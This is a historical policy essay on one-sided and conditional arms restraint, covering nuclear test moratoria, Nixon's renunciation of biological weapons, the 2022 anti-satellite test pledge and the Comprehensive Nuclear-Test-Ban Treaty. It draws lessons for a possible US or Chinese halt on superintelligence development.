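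Voters may see AI differently, because cutting emissions alone costs a country some money, while halting superintelligence development alone might, if the critics are right, cost it its security. A person could side with the majority in the Future of Life Institute's poll and still want American companies to continue if Chinese companies did. A pollster could find out how many people think so by asking half the sample about an American halt that China had joined and the other half about one it had refused to join.

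## One-sided nuclear restraint from 1958 to 1991

Between 1958 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each announced limits on their own nuclear weapons before the other had agreed to match them. Of the four best-known cases, three concerned nuclear tests, which designers use to check whether a new warhead works, and the fourth concerned short-range weapons. The stakes were far higher than in any laboratory game, but each case happened only once, while much else was changing between the two countries, so people still disagree about what caused the rival's response.

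### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet legislature decreed a halt to all Soviet nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to stop too. If they continued testing, the Soviet government would be free to resume. The decree was a first step with a continuation condition, but it was loosely drafted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests?* (1958) noted the same day that Moscow had given no date for the halt to begin. American officials replied immediately that a Soviet promise gave no assurance against cheating.

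President Dwight Eisenhower replied to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on April 8. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), he called it "peculiar" that the Soviet Union should promise to stop testing just after an unusually intense series of its own and just before a long-announced American series. He complained that the promise appeared in bold headlines and the exception "in small type". The US government publicly called the halt a propaganda manoeuvre, according to a news report in the archive Papers Past. American officials were also thinking about publicity. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the letter records that Eisenhower thought one possible counterproposal might "make Khrushchev squirm", but he left it out.

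The letter did offer joint technical work on detecting tests. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that summer and agreed that a control system was feasible. On August 22, Eisenhower made his own offer in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). If the other testing powers agreed in principle to negotiate a suspension with international controls, the United States would stop testing for one year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. It would extend the halt a year at a time only if inspections were working and wider arms control was making satisfactory progress.

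Khrushchev accepted talks from October 31 but rejected the conditions. The Soviet diplomat Arkadev (1958) sent Khrushchev's reasons to the United Nations in *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Khrushchev argued that a one-year suspension was meaningless because a year was exactly the time needed to prepare the next series of tests. He also argued that the United States had released the Soviet Union from its promise by carrying out over thirty explosions between April 28 and July 26.

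The Soviet Union then tested intensively from late September. The United States stopped on October 31, and Britain stopped too, but Soviet tests continued into November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared on November 7 that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation to stop. He continued the halt anyway, "for the time being", though insisting on his own condition would have ended the moratorium in its first week. Soviet testing then stopped, and none of the three powers tested for almost three years.

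Khrushchev blamed Western tests for the failure of his original halt. According to Time, American experts were certain that Moscow had begun planning its autumn series before finishing the spring one, because the United States needed 18 months to prepare a full-scale test. Officials in Washington knew that an American halt could look equally insincere. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a warning from August 1958 that a nine-month suspension would look like a plan to stop only until the next American series was ready. A halt that fits between two series requires a country to give up almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of good faith whatever the country intends.

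On August 28, 1959, the Soviet government pledged not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did, in a statement quoted in the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*. In December, Eisenhower let the American moratorium expire. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States free to test and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. Laboratory work on weapons would continue. The American halt nonetheless lasted another twenty months.

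Moscow announced on August 30, 1961, that it would resume nuclear testing, and it carried out a test two days later. American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, according to another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian, but Washington could do little with the warning except prepare a statement. Khrushchev said that Western threats of war over Germany had forced him to resume testing, according to *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* in the news digest Realtime 1960s. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall on August 13. The American negotiator Arthur Dean pointed instead to Khrushchev's boasts about a hundred-megaton bomb. France, a Western power outside the talks, had exploded its first bomb in 1960, which gave Moscow another argument for testing. But the United States and Britain had not resumed their own tests, so Moscow broke at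 least the spirit of the 1959 pledge.

The damage was limited. In a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project, the White House called the American stockpile "wholly adequate" for defence. The United States resumed underground testing about two weeks later.

### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

President John F. Kennedy's speech at American University on June 10, 1963, is the standard example of a unilateral step that worked. Kennedy (1963), in *American University Commencement*, announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to hold talks in Moscow on a complete test ban. Meanwhile, he said, the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He added, "We will not be the first to resume."

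The pledge therefore carried a continuation condition. Read literally, the condition was strict, because an atmospheric test by any country, not just the Soviet Union, would have released the United States. The pledge also required no immediate change in behaviour, because neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962. Kennedy's speech is a precedent for restraint that lasts while others hold back, and it does not support an American halt to AI development that continues whatever China does.

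Khrushchev welcomed the speech, and on July 2 he offered to accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and finished in ten days. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, and it took effect on October 10. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

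The sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave the best-known explanation in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He treated the months from June to November 1963 as a real-world test of the theory behind GRIT. In his account, each side answered the other's moves. The Soviet press printed Kennedy's speech in full, Khrushchev announced an end to the production of strategic bombers, and the two governments dropped objections to each other's positions at the United Nations. After the treaty, the United States agreed to sell wheat to the Soviet Union. By late autumn the exchange had slowed. Etzioni concluded that events broadly supported the theory.

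It is less clear whether Kennedy was deliberately following Osgood. Bidgood credits GRIT with helping Kennedy see past images of the Soviet Union as an enemy, and notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's 1962 book sent by someone in Ann Arbor, Michigan. That shows the book reached the White House, but not that Kennedy read it. Osgood joined an advisory board of the government's arms control agency only in 1964, after Kennedy's death.

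In other explanations, the speech matters less. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought both governments close to nuclear war, and Kennedy warned in the speech against confrontations that leave an adversary to choose between humiliation and war. The crisis could have made both leaders want a deal, in which case their gestures were more a sign of better relations than a cause of them. Khrushchev's change of mind gives this some support. In September 1961 he had rejected Kennedy's proposal to outlaw tests in the atmosphere, and in 1963 he accepted much the same thing. But the Soviet Union had completed a huge series of tests in the meantime, so the crisis may not fully explain the change.

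The speech cannot have brought about the Moscow talks either, since Kennedy announced them as already agreed. He also mentioned a proposed direct line between the two capitals, so the governments' formal agreement to it on June 20 wasn't simply a response to his pledge. The pledge may still have influenced what the talks achieved. The three leaders had been aiming for a complete test ban, but the treaty they got centred on atmospheric tests, which both superpowers were already refraining from.

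Kennedy's pledge required little sacrifice from the United States, as Etzioni recognised. The country had carried out about twice as many tests as the Soviet Union, would need a year or two to absorb the latest results, and could continue testing underground. The National Security Archive argues that the treaty even helped both sides develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The pledge probably helped two governments that already wanted a limited agreement to reach it quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that a gesture can persuade a government to stop testing when it wants to continue.

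### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, tried a more demanding version by halting underground tests, the only kind that the Soviet Union and the United States still carried out. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reported in April that Moscow would stop testing on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and would probably cancel the halt if the United States did not follow. The halt was to last until January 1, 1986, and Gorbachev would extend it if the Americans also refrained (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

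Washington refused. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, called the halt a "propaganda" ploy, according to a news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. Reagan instead invited Soviet observers to the next American tests. The report also quotes a complaint, apparently about warheads for the new Soviet SS-24 and SS-25 missiles, that "we haven't even come to that stage yet". If so, Washington thought Moscow had chosen a time when it needed tests less than the United States did, much as Eisenhower had in 1958.

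Gorbachev extended the halt anyway. In March 1986, he promised not to test until the next American explosion, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*. The United States tested later that month and again in April, and Moscow said it was free to resume. But in May, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, Gorbachev renewed the halt, and in August he extended it to January 1, 1987. The United States kept testing throughout. The Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987, after the first American test of that year.

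Like Eisenhower in November 1958, Gorbachev had continued his halt after his rival broke his condition. A continuation condition allows a government to end its restraint but doesn't oblige it to, and a leader who has staked his reputation on restraint may be slow to give it up. This patience can make a halt last long enough for the rival to join, as it did in 1958, but it may also let a rival who refuses benefit from the halt for well over a year.

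American officials gave two kinds of reason for refusing. One kind concerned the value of testing, and even perfect proof that the Soviet Union had stopped would not have answered it. White House spokesman Larry Speakes described nuclear weapons as "an important element of our deterrent force". In August 1986, a State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

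Other objections concerned trust. In December 1985, Reagan reported "a pattern of Soviet noncompliance" with arms control commitments, and the list in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* includes the Limited Test Ban Treaty itself. Declassified documents from the National Security Archive (2016) show that many American officials also treated Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 as propaganda, although Reagan welcomed it.

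The Soviet government did want publicity for the moratorium. FBIS (1986), an analysis by the American service that monitored foreign media, described Gorbachev as courting Western opinion while also trying to reassure the Soviet public and military that the moratorium would not endanger them. He publicly called the alarm in letters he had received "justified". He would hardly have needed to defend the moratorium at home if it had involved no sacrifice. It was probably both a sincere offer and a publicity campaign, and American officials who noticed the campaign took it as grounds to dismiss the offer.

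The moratorium may have had a delayed effect. The National Security Archive traces a path from Gorbachev's abolition plan, through debates inside the American government, to his summit with Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986. The moratorium perhaps strengthened his reputation for seriousness in the same period. But it did not achieve its stated purpose of getting the United States to stop testing.

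### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in America's tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for use on the battlefield or at sea. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical weapons, remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and reduce its stockpile of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. Bush invited the Soviet Union to respond but did not make the cuts conditional on its answer.

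Gorbachev largely matched them on October 5, eight days later. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, repeated Gorbachev's pledges with slightly deeper cuts. Of the four cases, this one began with the fewest conditions and achieved the most. Sokov and Potter put the total reduction at 25,000 weapons or more, which they describe as a deeper cut than under any treaty. By one unofficial estimate, the Soviet stockpile fell from almost 22,000 in 1991 to about 5,000 in the early 2000s, including retired weapons awaiting dismantlement.

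Bidgood counts Bush's initiative as another success for GRIT, but Soviet leaders had their own reasons to act. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and they feared losing control of tactical nuclear weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. The Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition coalition with an armed wing, had tried to seize some. The Soviet military had begun moving these weapons out of most of the republics before Bush spoke. Gorbachev, in political trouble at home, also wanted to improve his standing with Bush.

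The weapons had also lost much of their value to the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff first proposed giving up all the tactical weapons at sea, but civilians in the Defense Department insisted on storing some of the cruise missile warheads. Neither military had to give up something it badly wanted, and Bush's announcement seems to have given Gorbachev an occasion to do what his own officers had started, but faster and on a larger scale.

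The initiatives were made quickly, without procedures for verification or exchanging data, and the two sides soon disagreed about what they had promised. Some warheads were to go into "central storage". American officials took this to mean sites far from the bases where missiles and aircraft were deployed, while Russian officials took it to mean any site run by the department responsible for nuclear weapons, even one at a naval base. Gorbachev had proposed negotiating a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, but the US government was not ready to do so.

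The Russian record is hard to judge because Russia had never disclosed how many tactical weapons it started with, so nobody outside the country could check its figures. In 2004, Russian diplomats said that their country had eliminated 75 percent of the Soviet tactical weapons and had almost finished. Six months later, Moscow announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, which it called a goodwill gesture. In 2007, the general in charge of the warheads said that the cut exceeded the 64 percent that Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised. In 2018, the Foreign Ministry declared the initiatives "fully relevant" again.

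Sokov and Potter believe the reductions continued despite these changes of tone, though at a slower pace. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* gives two recent figures for Russia's non-strategic warheads, up to 2,000 from an American admiral and 1,477 from the Federation of American Scientists. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), a significant increase that US Strategic Command predicted five years earlier has not happened.

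Later presidents found the method hard to repeat. In 2013, Barack Obama proposed that the United States and Russia lower their limit on strategic warheads by about a third through a joint declaration. Russia refused to discuss lower limits unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

### Why 1963 and 1985 ended differently

Kennedy and Gorbachev each promised to hold back from nuclear testing as long as the other side did the same, but they got opposite results. The two cases differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the results.

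| | 1963 | 1985 to 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| What the promise covered | Atmospheric tests | All tests |
| Rival's interest in testing | The Soviet Union had finished a large series and could continue underground | The United States wanted to go on testing its warheads |
| Detectability | Other countries could detect atmospheric explosions from afar | Small underground explosions could pass for earthquakes |
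| Sender's reputation | The United States had kept its halt until Moscow resumed in 1961 | Reagan accused Moscow of breaking several agreements |
| Timing | Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, with talks already agreed | The American side believed it was behind in testing |

Conditions were more favourable in 1963 on every row of the table, so comparing the two cases cannot establish which difference mattered most. Other episodes provide some evidence about detection. Atmospheric tests were as easy to detect in September 1961 as in 1963, yet Khrushchev rejected a ban on them the first time, when his new test series had barely begun. In 1991, Gorbachev reciprocated without any means of checking what the Americans did. Easy detection was therefore not enough to secure a response, and not always necessary for one. Gorbachev said in November 1985 that he was open to international verification,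 but this did not persuade the Reagan administration either.

A bad reputation did not rule out a response, since Eisenhower deeply distrusted Khrushchev in November 1958 and still kept the American halt going. The explanation that best fits the cases is the rival's own interest in continuing to test or build weapons. The rival followed when it had little use for the tests or weapons in question, but not when it expected to gain from more of them. Timing seems to have mattered largely because it changed that interest. This conclusion rests on a handful of episodes, and a rival's interest is easier to identify afterwards than in advance.

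### Checking the same factors for AI training

Outsiders can only partly judge how much a government wants to keep training more powerful AI. Budgets, chip purchases and official plans show what it does while its rival is racing, which may differ from what it would do if the rival stopped. The 1963 treaty also succeeded partly because it left both sides another way to develop weapons. An AI agreement that banned only the largest training runs might win acceptance for the same reason, because companies could still pursue the same abilities through better training methods. A ban on superintelligence is meant to close every route, so it is more like the complete test ban that the United States refused in 1985.

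A training run would be harder to detect than an atmospheric nuclear explosion, because the explosion spreads radioactive debris across borders and a training run releases nothing so distinctive. Without inspectors inside the data centres, verifying a halt in training would be more like verifying a halt in underground tests in the 1980s than a halt in atmospheric tests in 1963.

Preparation can continue unseen during a visible halt. Monitors in 1959 could listen for explosions, but not for the weapons research that Eisenhower openly said would continue. An AI company could likewise stop training and use the pause to design its next model and build a larger data centre to train it. Chinese officials would have good reason to discount an American pause that began just after a major release, as Eisenhower discounted the Soviet halt of March 1958. A pause that interrupted a training run would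 be more persuasive. Release dates are public, so outsiders could at least roughly check the timing.

A sender's reputation is the easiest of these factors to research, because treaties and accusations of cheating leave a public record. But the United States and China have no history of keeping or breaking AI agreements with each other, so officials would have to judge from conduct in other fields. The Reagan administration listed Soviet violations of agreements ranging from missile treaties to the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which suggests that a suspicious government will find many examples of bad conduct to cite.

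The largest difference is what happens if the halt fails. Kennedy described both superpowers as having "large and relatively invulnerable nuclear forces", which a few months of extra testing would not overturn. The Soviet Union's surprise resumption of testing in 1961 therefore left US security largely intact. An AI lead of six or seven months offers much less protection. If a rival prepared in secret during a halt and then resumed, the country that had observed the halt might not find out until the new model was running.

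## One-sided restraint on biological and anti-satellite weapons

The United States has already stopped work on a weapon while its main rival continued in secret. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning them and violated it from the day it took effect, but the United States suffered little harm. In 2022, the United States took a smaller step by pledging not to carry out certain anti-satellite tests. Most countries supported the pledge, but Russia and China did not. Both steps helped create an international rule, but neither restrained the main rival.

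### Why Nixon set no condition

Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in 1969, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. By October, officials were considering three options for biological weapons: keep a full arsenal, keep only agents that make people ill without killing them, or keep only research. The State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* shows that most, including Laird's department, favored only defensive research, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff might want to keep some offensive weapons.

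The talking points give several reasons. Biological weapons were hard to control, and their value for deterrence or retaliation was "doubtful at best". The United States could quickly resume production if it kept its researchers and existing plant ready. Britain had also proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and the United States could support the treaty only if it limited its own program to defense.

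In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons and asked for plans to dispose of the stockpile. He did not make this conditional on Soviet conduct, though the CIA was to keep monitoring other countries' programs. The United States would, however, keep chemical weapons to deter or respond to a chemical attack, and promised only not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first.

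Officials thus kept the weapon they expected to need against a rival that had it, and gave up biological weapons, for which they expected no such need. They thought the country would do better by stopping regardless of what the Soviet Union did, so their choice was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. A start condition would only have delayed a decision worth making anyway.

Nixon may have had other motives. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that he wanted to convince poorer countries that these weapons had little military use, although secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a large scale. The government was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. On this account, the United States was able to give up effective biological weapons because it had nuclear ones.

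### The treaty and the program it failed to stop

Nixon's renunciation allowed American diplomats to support a separate treaty on biological weapons. The United States had opposed one in 1967 and 1968, according to slides from CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland. After Nixon's decision, it backed the British proposal. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in 1971.

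The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect in March 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. More than 180 states have joined. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the final American and Soviet text left out on-site verification and a ban on research, both of which were in the British draft. The United States had already given up its own weapons, so it had little left to offer in exchange for inspections.

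At the end of 1971, while the treaty was taking shape, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own program. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start production if war with the United States seemed near. Together they could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. By 1990, the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

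The Soviet biological weapons program did not depend on American behavior. It began in 1928, when no other country had one. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes it as stagnant by the late 1960s, when some military officials wanted to close it because nuclear weapons seemed to make it unnecessary. Zilinskas thinks the American renunciation may have strengthened their case.

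Two men helped defeat them. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern genetics, which Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed. He reportedly told the leadership that the country needed genetic engineering for biological weapons. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing program, was his main military ally. Zilinskas believes Smirnov probably told doubters that the Americans had merely moved their weapons work into companies and universities. This was hard to disprove, even after Nixon's decision, because American biotechnology was still advancing in the open.

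### What Soviet officials believed

The United States tried to show that it had stopped making biological weapons. American and foreign journalists watched it destroy its stocks. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons laboratories that the government was converting to cancer research. But the conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained that his visit was superficial.

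Soviet weapons scientists later told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend KGB briefings claiming that the American program continued. Some found the briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the truth but did not necessarily pass it on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects.

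The Americans also undermined their own signal. Since 1965, the FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

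It is uncertain how much damage the false reports did. A 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be right, since false reports might have enlarged one part of a program that Moscow would have expanded anyway. The Soviet documents that would settle the question remain secret, and the scientists who talked had no access to decisions at the top.

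An American halt on superintelligence would meet the same kind of suspicion. American companies would still have their researchers and, under most proposals, many of their chips, so a Chinese official who wanted to continue a project could claim that the forbidden work had moved elsewhere. Exemptions would increase the suspicion. Nixon's decision allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defense required it, and a ban that allowed safety research on very powerful models would raise similar doubts.

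### Why the deception did little harm

American biological weapons could not have protected anyone from Soviet ones. The United States kept its research on vaccines and other defenses, which might have offered some protection. It also kept a nuclear arsenal to deter or respond to an attack.

Leitenberg found that Soviet bombers could not have delivered biological weapons to the continental United States apart from Alaska, and found no evidence of a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile. The likely targets were in Europe and China, so America's allies bore more of the risk than America did. In 1990, after nearly two decades of Soviet work on genetic engineering, the stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains.

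The program also endangered the people around it. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a production plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over parts of the city and six villages.

The United States was partly lucky, since the war the Soviet Union was preparing for never happened. Zilinskas argues that NATO countries were poorly prepared for germs aimed at people, livestock or crops, and that smallpox or plague could have killed many survivors of a nuclear exchange. But a stockpile of American germs would have done little to protect those survivors.

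The treaty gave Western governments grounds to complain but no way to force compliance. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* reports that after a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989, Soviet officials decided to keep hiding the program. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it. Gorbachev knew about the program but repeatedly denied it. Yeltsin admitted that the program existed in 1992, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

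### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

On November 15, 2021, Russia fired a missile at one of its own dead satellites while Russian cosmonauts were aboard the International Space Station. The collision produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris and forced the station's crew to take shelter, according to Payload's *Australia Bans Direct-Ascent ASAT Testing*.

Five months later, on April 18, 2022, the United States became the first spacefaring country to renounce destructive tests of this kind (Kimball, 2022, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*). The pledge covered direct-ascent missiles, which fly from the Earth's surface straight to their target, and did not depend on what Russia or China did. The White House said it wanted to establish a new international norm.

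The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had destroyed a satellite in 2008 with a modified missile-defense interceptor, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), it had not since the Cold War declared an intention to field a dedicated weapon of this type. It could also keep developing such missiles by testing them against simulated targets, which leaves no debris.

Canada joined the US pledge on anti-satellite tests in May 2022, followed by New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). Australia joined next. By October 20, 2023, there were 37 participants, including every member of the European Union, and a space industry statement published by the Secure World Foundation (2024) gave the same figure in June 2024. The United States was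 the only participant that had ever carried out such a test. The other three countries that had done so, Russia, China and India, had not made the pledge.

In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution supporting an end to direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) found that the opponents gave very similar reasons. Both sides argued about how narrow the resolution was, the earlier tests, and whether voluntary norms could substitute for a binding treaty. A country that asked others not to test after testing its own weapon was bound to look self-interested.

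The pledge helped the United States diplomatically. Russia and China had long promoted their own draft treaty on weapons in space. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, Washington had opposed it without offering an alternative, which often put American diplomats on the defensive at the UN. The pledge gave them a proposal that most governments could support. There is no sign that Russia or China has joined since. It is less clear whether the American commitment still stands in 2026, because it is a policy statement that a president can drop without Senate approval.

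### If the weapon were superintelligence

Both American steps were safe because the United States could match its rival without what it gave up. Whether that would be true of superintelligence depends mainly on whether the country that built it could control it.

If nobody could control a superintelligence, an American one would protect Americans from a Chinese one no better than American anthrax would have protected them from Soviet anthrax. The United States would give up little by stopping and would have no reason to wait for China to stop first. But it would be less safe than it was in the 1970s, because Moscow could store its biological weapons without using them, while nobody could safely store an uncontrolled superintelligence. The United States would therefore still need China to stop.

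A secret superintelligence program might be fatal to the United States if the builder could control the result. American nuclear weapons compensated for the biological weapons the country had renounced, but it would have nothing comparable against a superintelligence able to disarm a nuclear power. The Soviet biological weapons program ran for some 18 years after its expansion before a defector revealed it. A Chinese superintelligence project hidden equally well would have won long before anyone exposed it.

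An American halt gives up more if the builder is more likely to be able to control superintelligence. Suppose that China will secretly carry on, that one of the two countries will build superintelligence, and that the United States would have a 60 percent chance of finishing first if it raced. If the builder has a 10 percent chance of controlling the result, a halt gives up a 6 percent chance of a safe victory. If the chance of control is 80 percent, it gives up a 48 percent chance. In this example, the halt doesn't reduce the danger of an uncontrolled system, because China builds superintelligence anyway. But a halt could change the first assumption by persuading China to stop or by bringing in allies who can slow it down.

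Allies could do more to restrain AI development than they could to restrain anti-satellite testing. Germany and New Zealand had no anti-satellite tests to give up and could not stop Russia from testing. If an American halt persuaded the Netherlands to restrict its exports of chipmaking machines and Taiwan to restrict its exports of chips, they could slow China's AI development.

Shared danger alone is less likely to bring China in. Russia's missile test threatened its own cosmonauts, and the Soviet anthrax plant stood in a Soviet city. Both governments accepted those risks to get weapons they wanted. An American government could instead make a pledge as narrow as the one in 2022, renouncing one dangerous practice that brings little advantage, such as training its most powerful models without outside safety checks. Other countries could join without giving up much, but the race to superintelligence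 would continue, just as the 2022 pledge left countries free to keep developing anti-satellite missiles.

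## Treaties and pledges that waited for others

The United States gave up biological weapons and destructive anti-satellite tests without asking for anything in return, but governments more often promise restraint only if others accept it too. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) still has no legal force thirty years after the UN General Assembly adopted it, because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also depended on enough countries joining, yet it took effect on the earliest date its terms allowed.

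### Forty-four states with a veto

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty left legal. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it. By August 2026, 179 countries had ratified, but ratifications from nine of the 44 were missing. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. Any one of the nine can keep the treaty from taking effect.

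According to the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, negotiators left this rule until the last months of the talks. Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that every state able to test a nuclear weapon should join first, meaning the five declared nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. The United States would have accepted the five declared powers plus any forty other countries. Britain suggested a formula that covered only the eight, but India, China and Israel objected to being singled out, so the drafters looked for a longer list that would include the eight less conspicuously.

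FAS's *Annex 1 to the Treaty* explains the formula the negotiators chose. A state is on the list if it belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, on June 18, 1996, and if the International Atomic Energy Agency listed it as having a nuclear power or research reactor. The conference had decided to admit Israel only the day before that cutoff. The formula also gave a veto to countries with no interest in nuclear weapons, such as Bangladesh. Bangladesh complained that it was one of the world's poorest nations and would have to decide on ratification by "budgetary arithmetic", though it later ratified.

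India was the main target of the rule and resented it most. An earlier draft had listed the 37 countries hosting important monitoring stations, and India withdrew its stations from the network in response. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would accept nothing that affected its "sovereign right to decide". The final list used reactors instead of stations, partly because India could not withdraw from it as easily. The rule was meant to make India join, but it gave India a reason, or at least an excuse, to refuse. India then blocked the treaty in Geneva, and the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly instead.

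On June 20, 1996, the chairman of the talks, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, proposed keeping a strict list for only five years. If some states on the list had still not ratified by then, 75 ratifications would be enough to bring the treaty into force soon afterwards. Any country that had ratified could first ask for a conference, which would decide by a two-thirds majority. France, the United States and most other delegations wanted some kind of flexible rule, but Russia and Britain immediately rejected this one, and China also opposed any waiver. The treaty instead provides for regular conferences on how to speed up ratification, which several delegates predicted would do little more than express concern. After the fourteenth, in 2025, the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, reported that participants regretted "the long stalemate".

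Some of the missing states are waiting for each other. Russia revoked its ratification to match the status of the United States, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks China would probably ratify if the United States did. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Egypt told the 2025 conference that calling for the test ban treaty's entry into force was not viable without also bringing every country into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American ratification might therefore bring in China and Russia, but it would do little to satisfy Egypt, and India's objections would remain.

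### Why testing mostly stopped anyway

Governments carried out over 2,000 nuclear tests before the CTBT opened for signature. Fewer than a dozen tests have followed, six of them by North Korea, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiators began work on the treaty. Each large nuclear power adopted its own moratorium.

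Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, argues that the treaty still helped by establishing an international norm against testing. The dates partly support her argument. The two superpowers stopped testing without the treaty, but France and China held their last tests in 1996, the year it opened for signature. They may have wanted to finish before a ban made further tests embarrassing. Countries that already had tested designs and could keep their laboratories working also gave up fairly little by stopping.

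These moratoria are conditional. When Russia revoked its ratification, it said it would not test as long as the United States didn't, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. On October 30, 2025, Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, tests the weapons, and that later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights.

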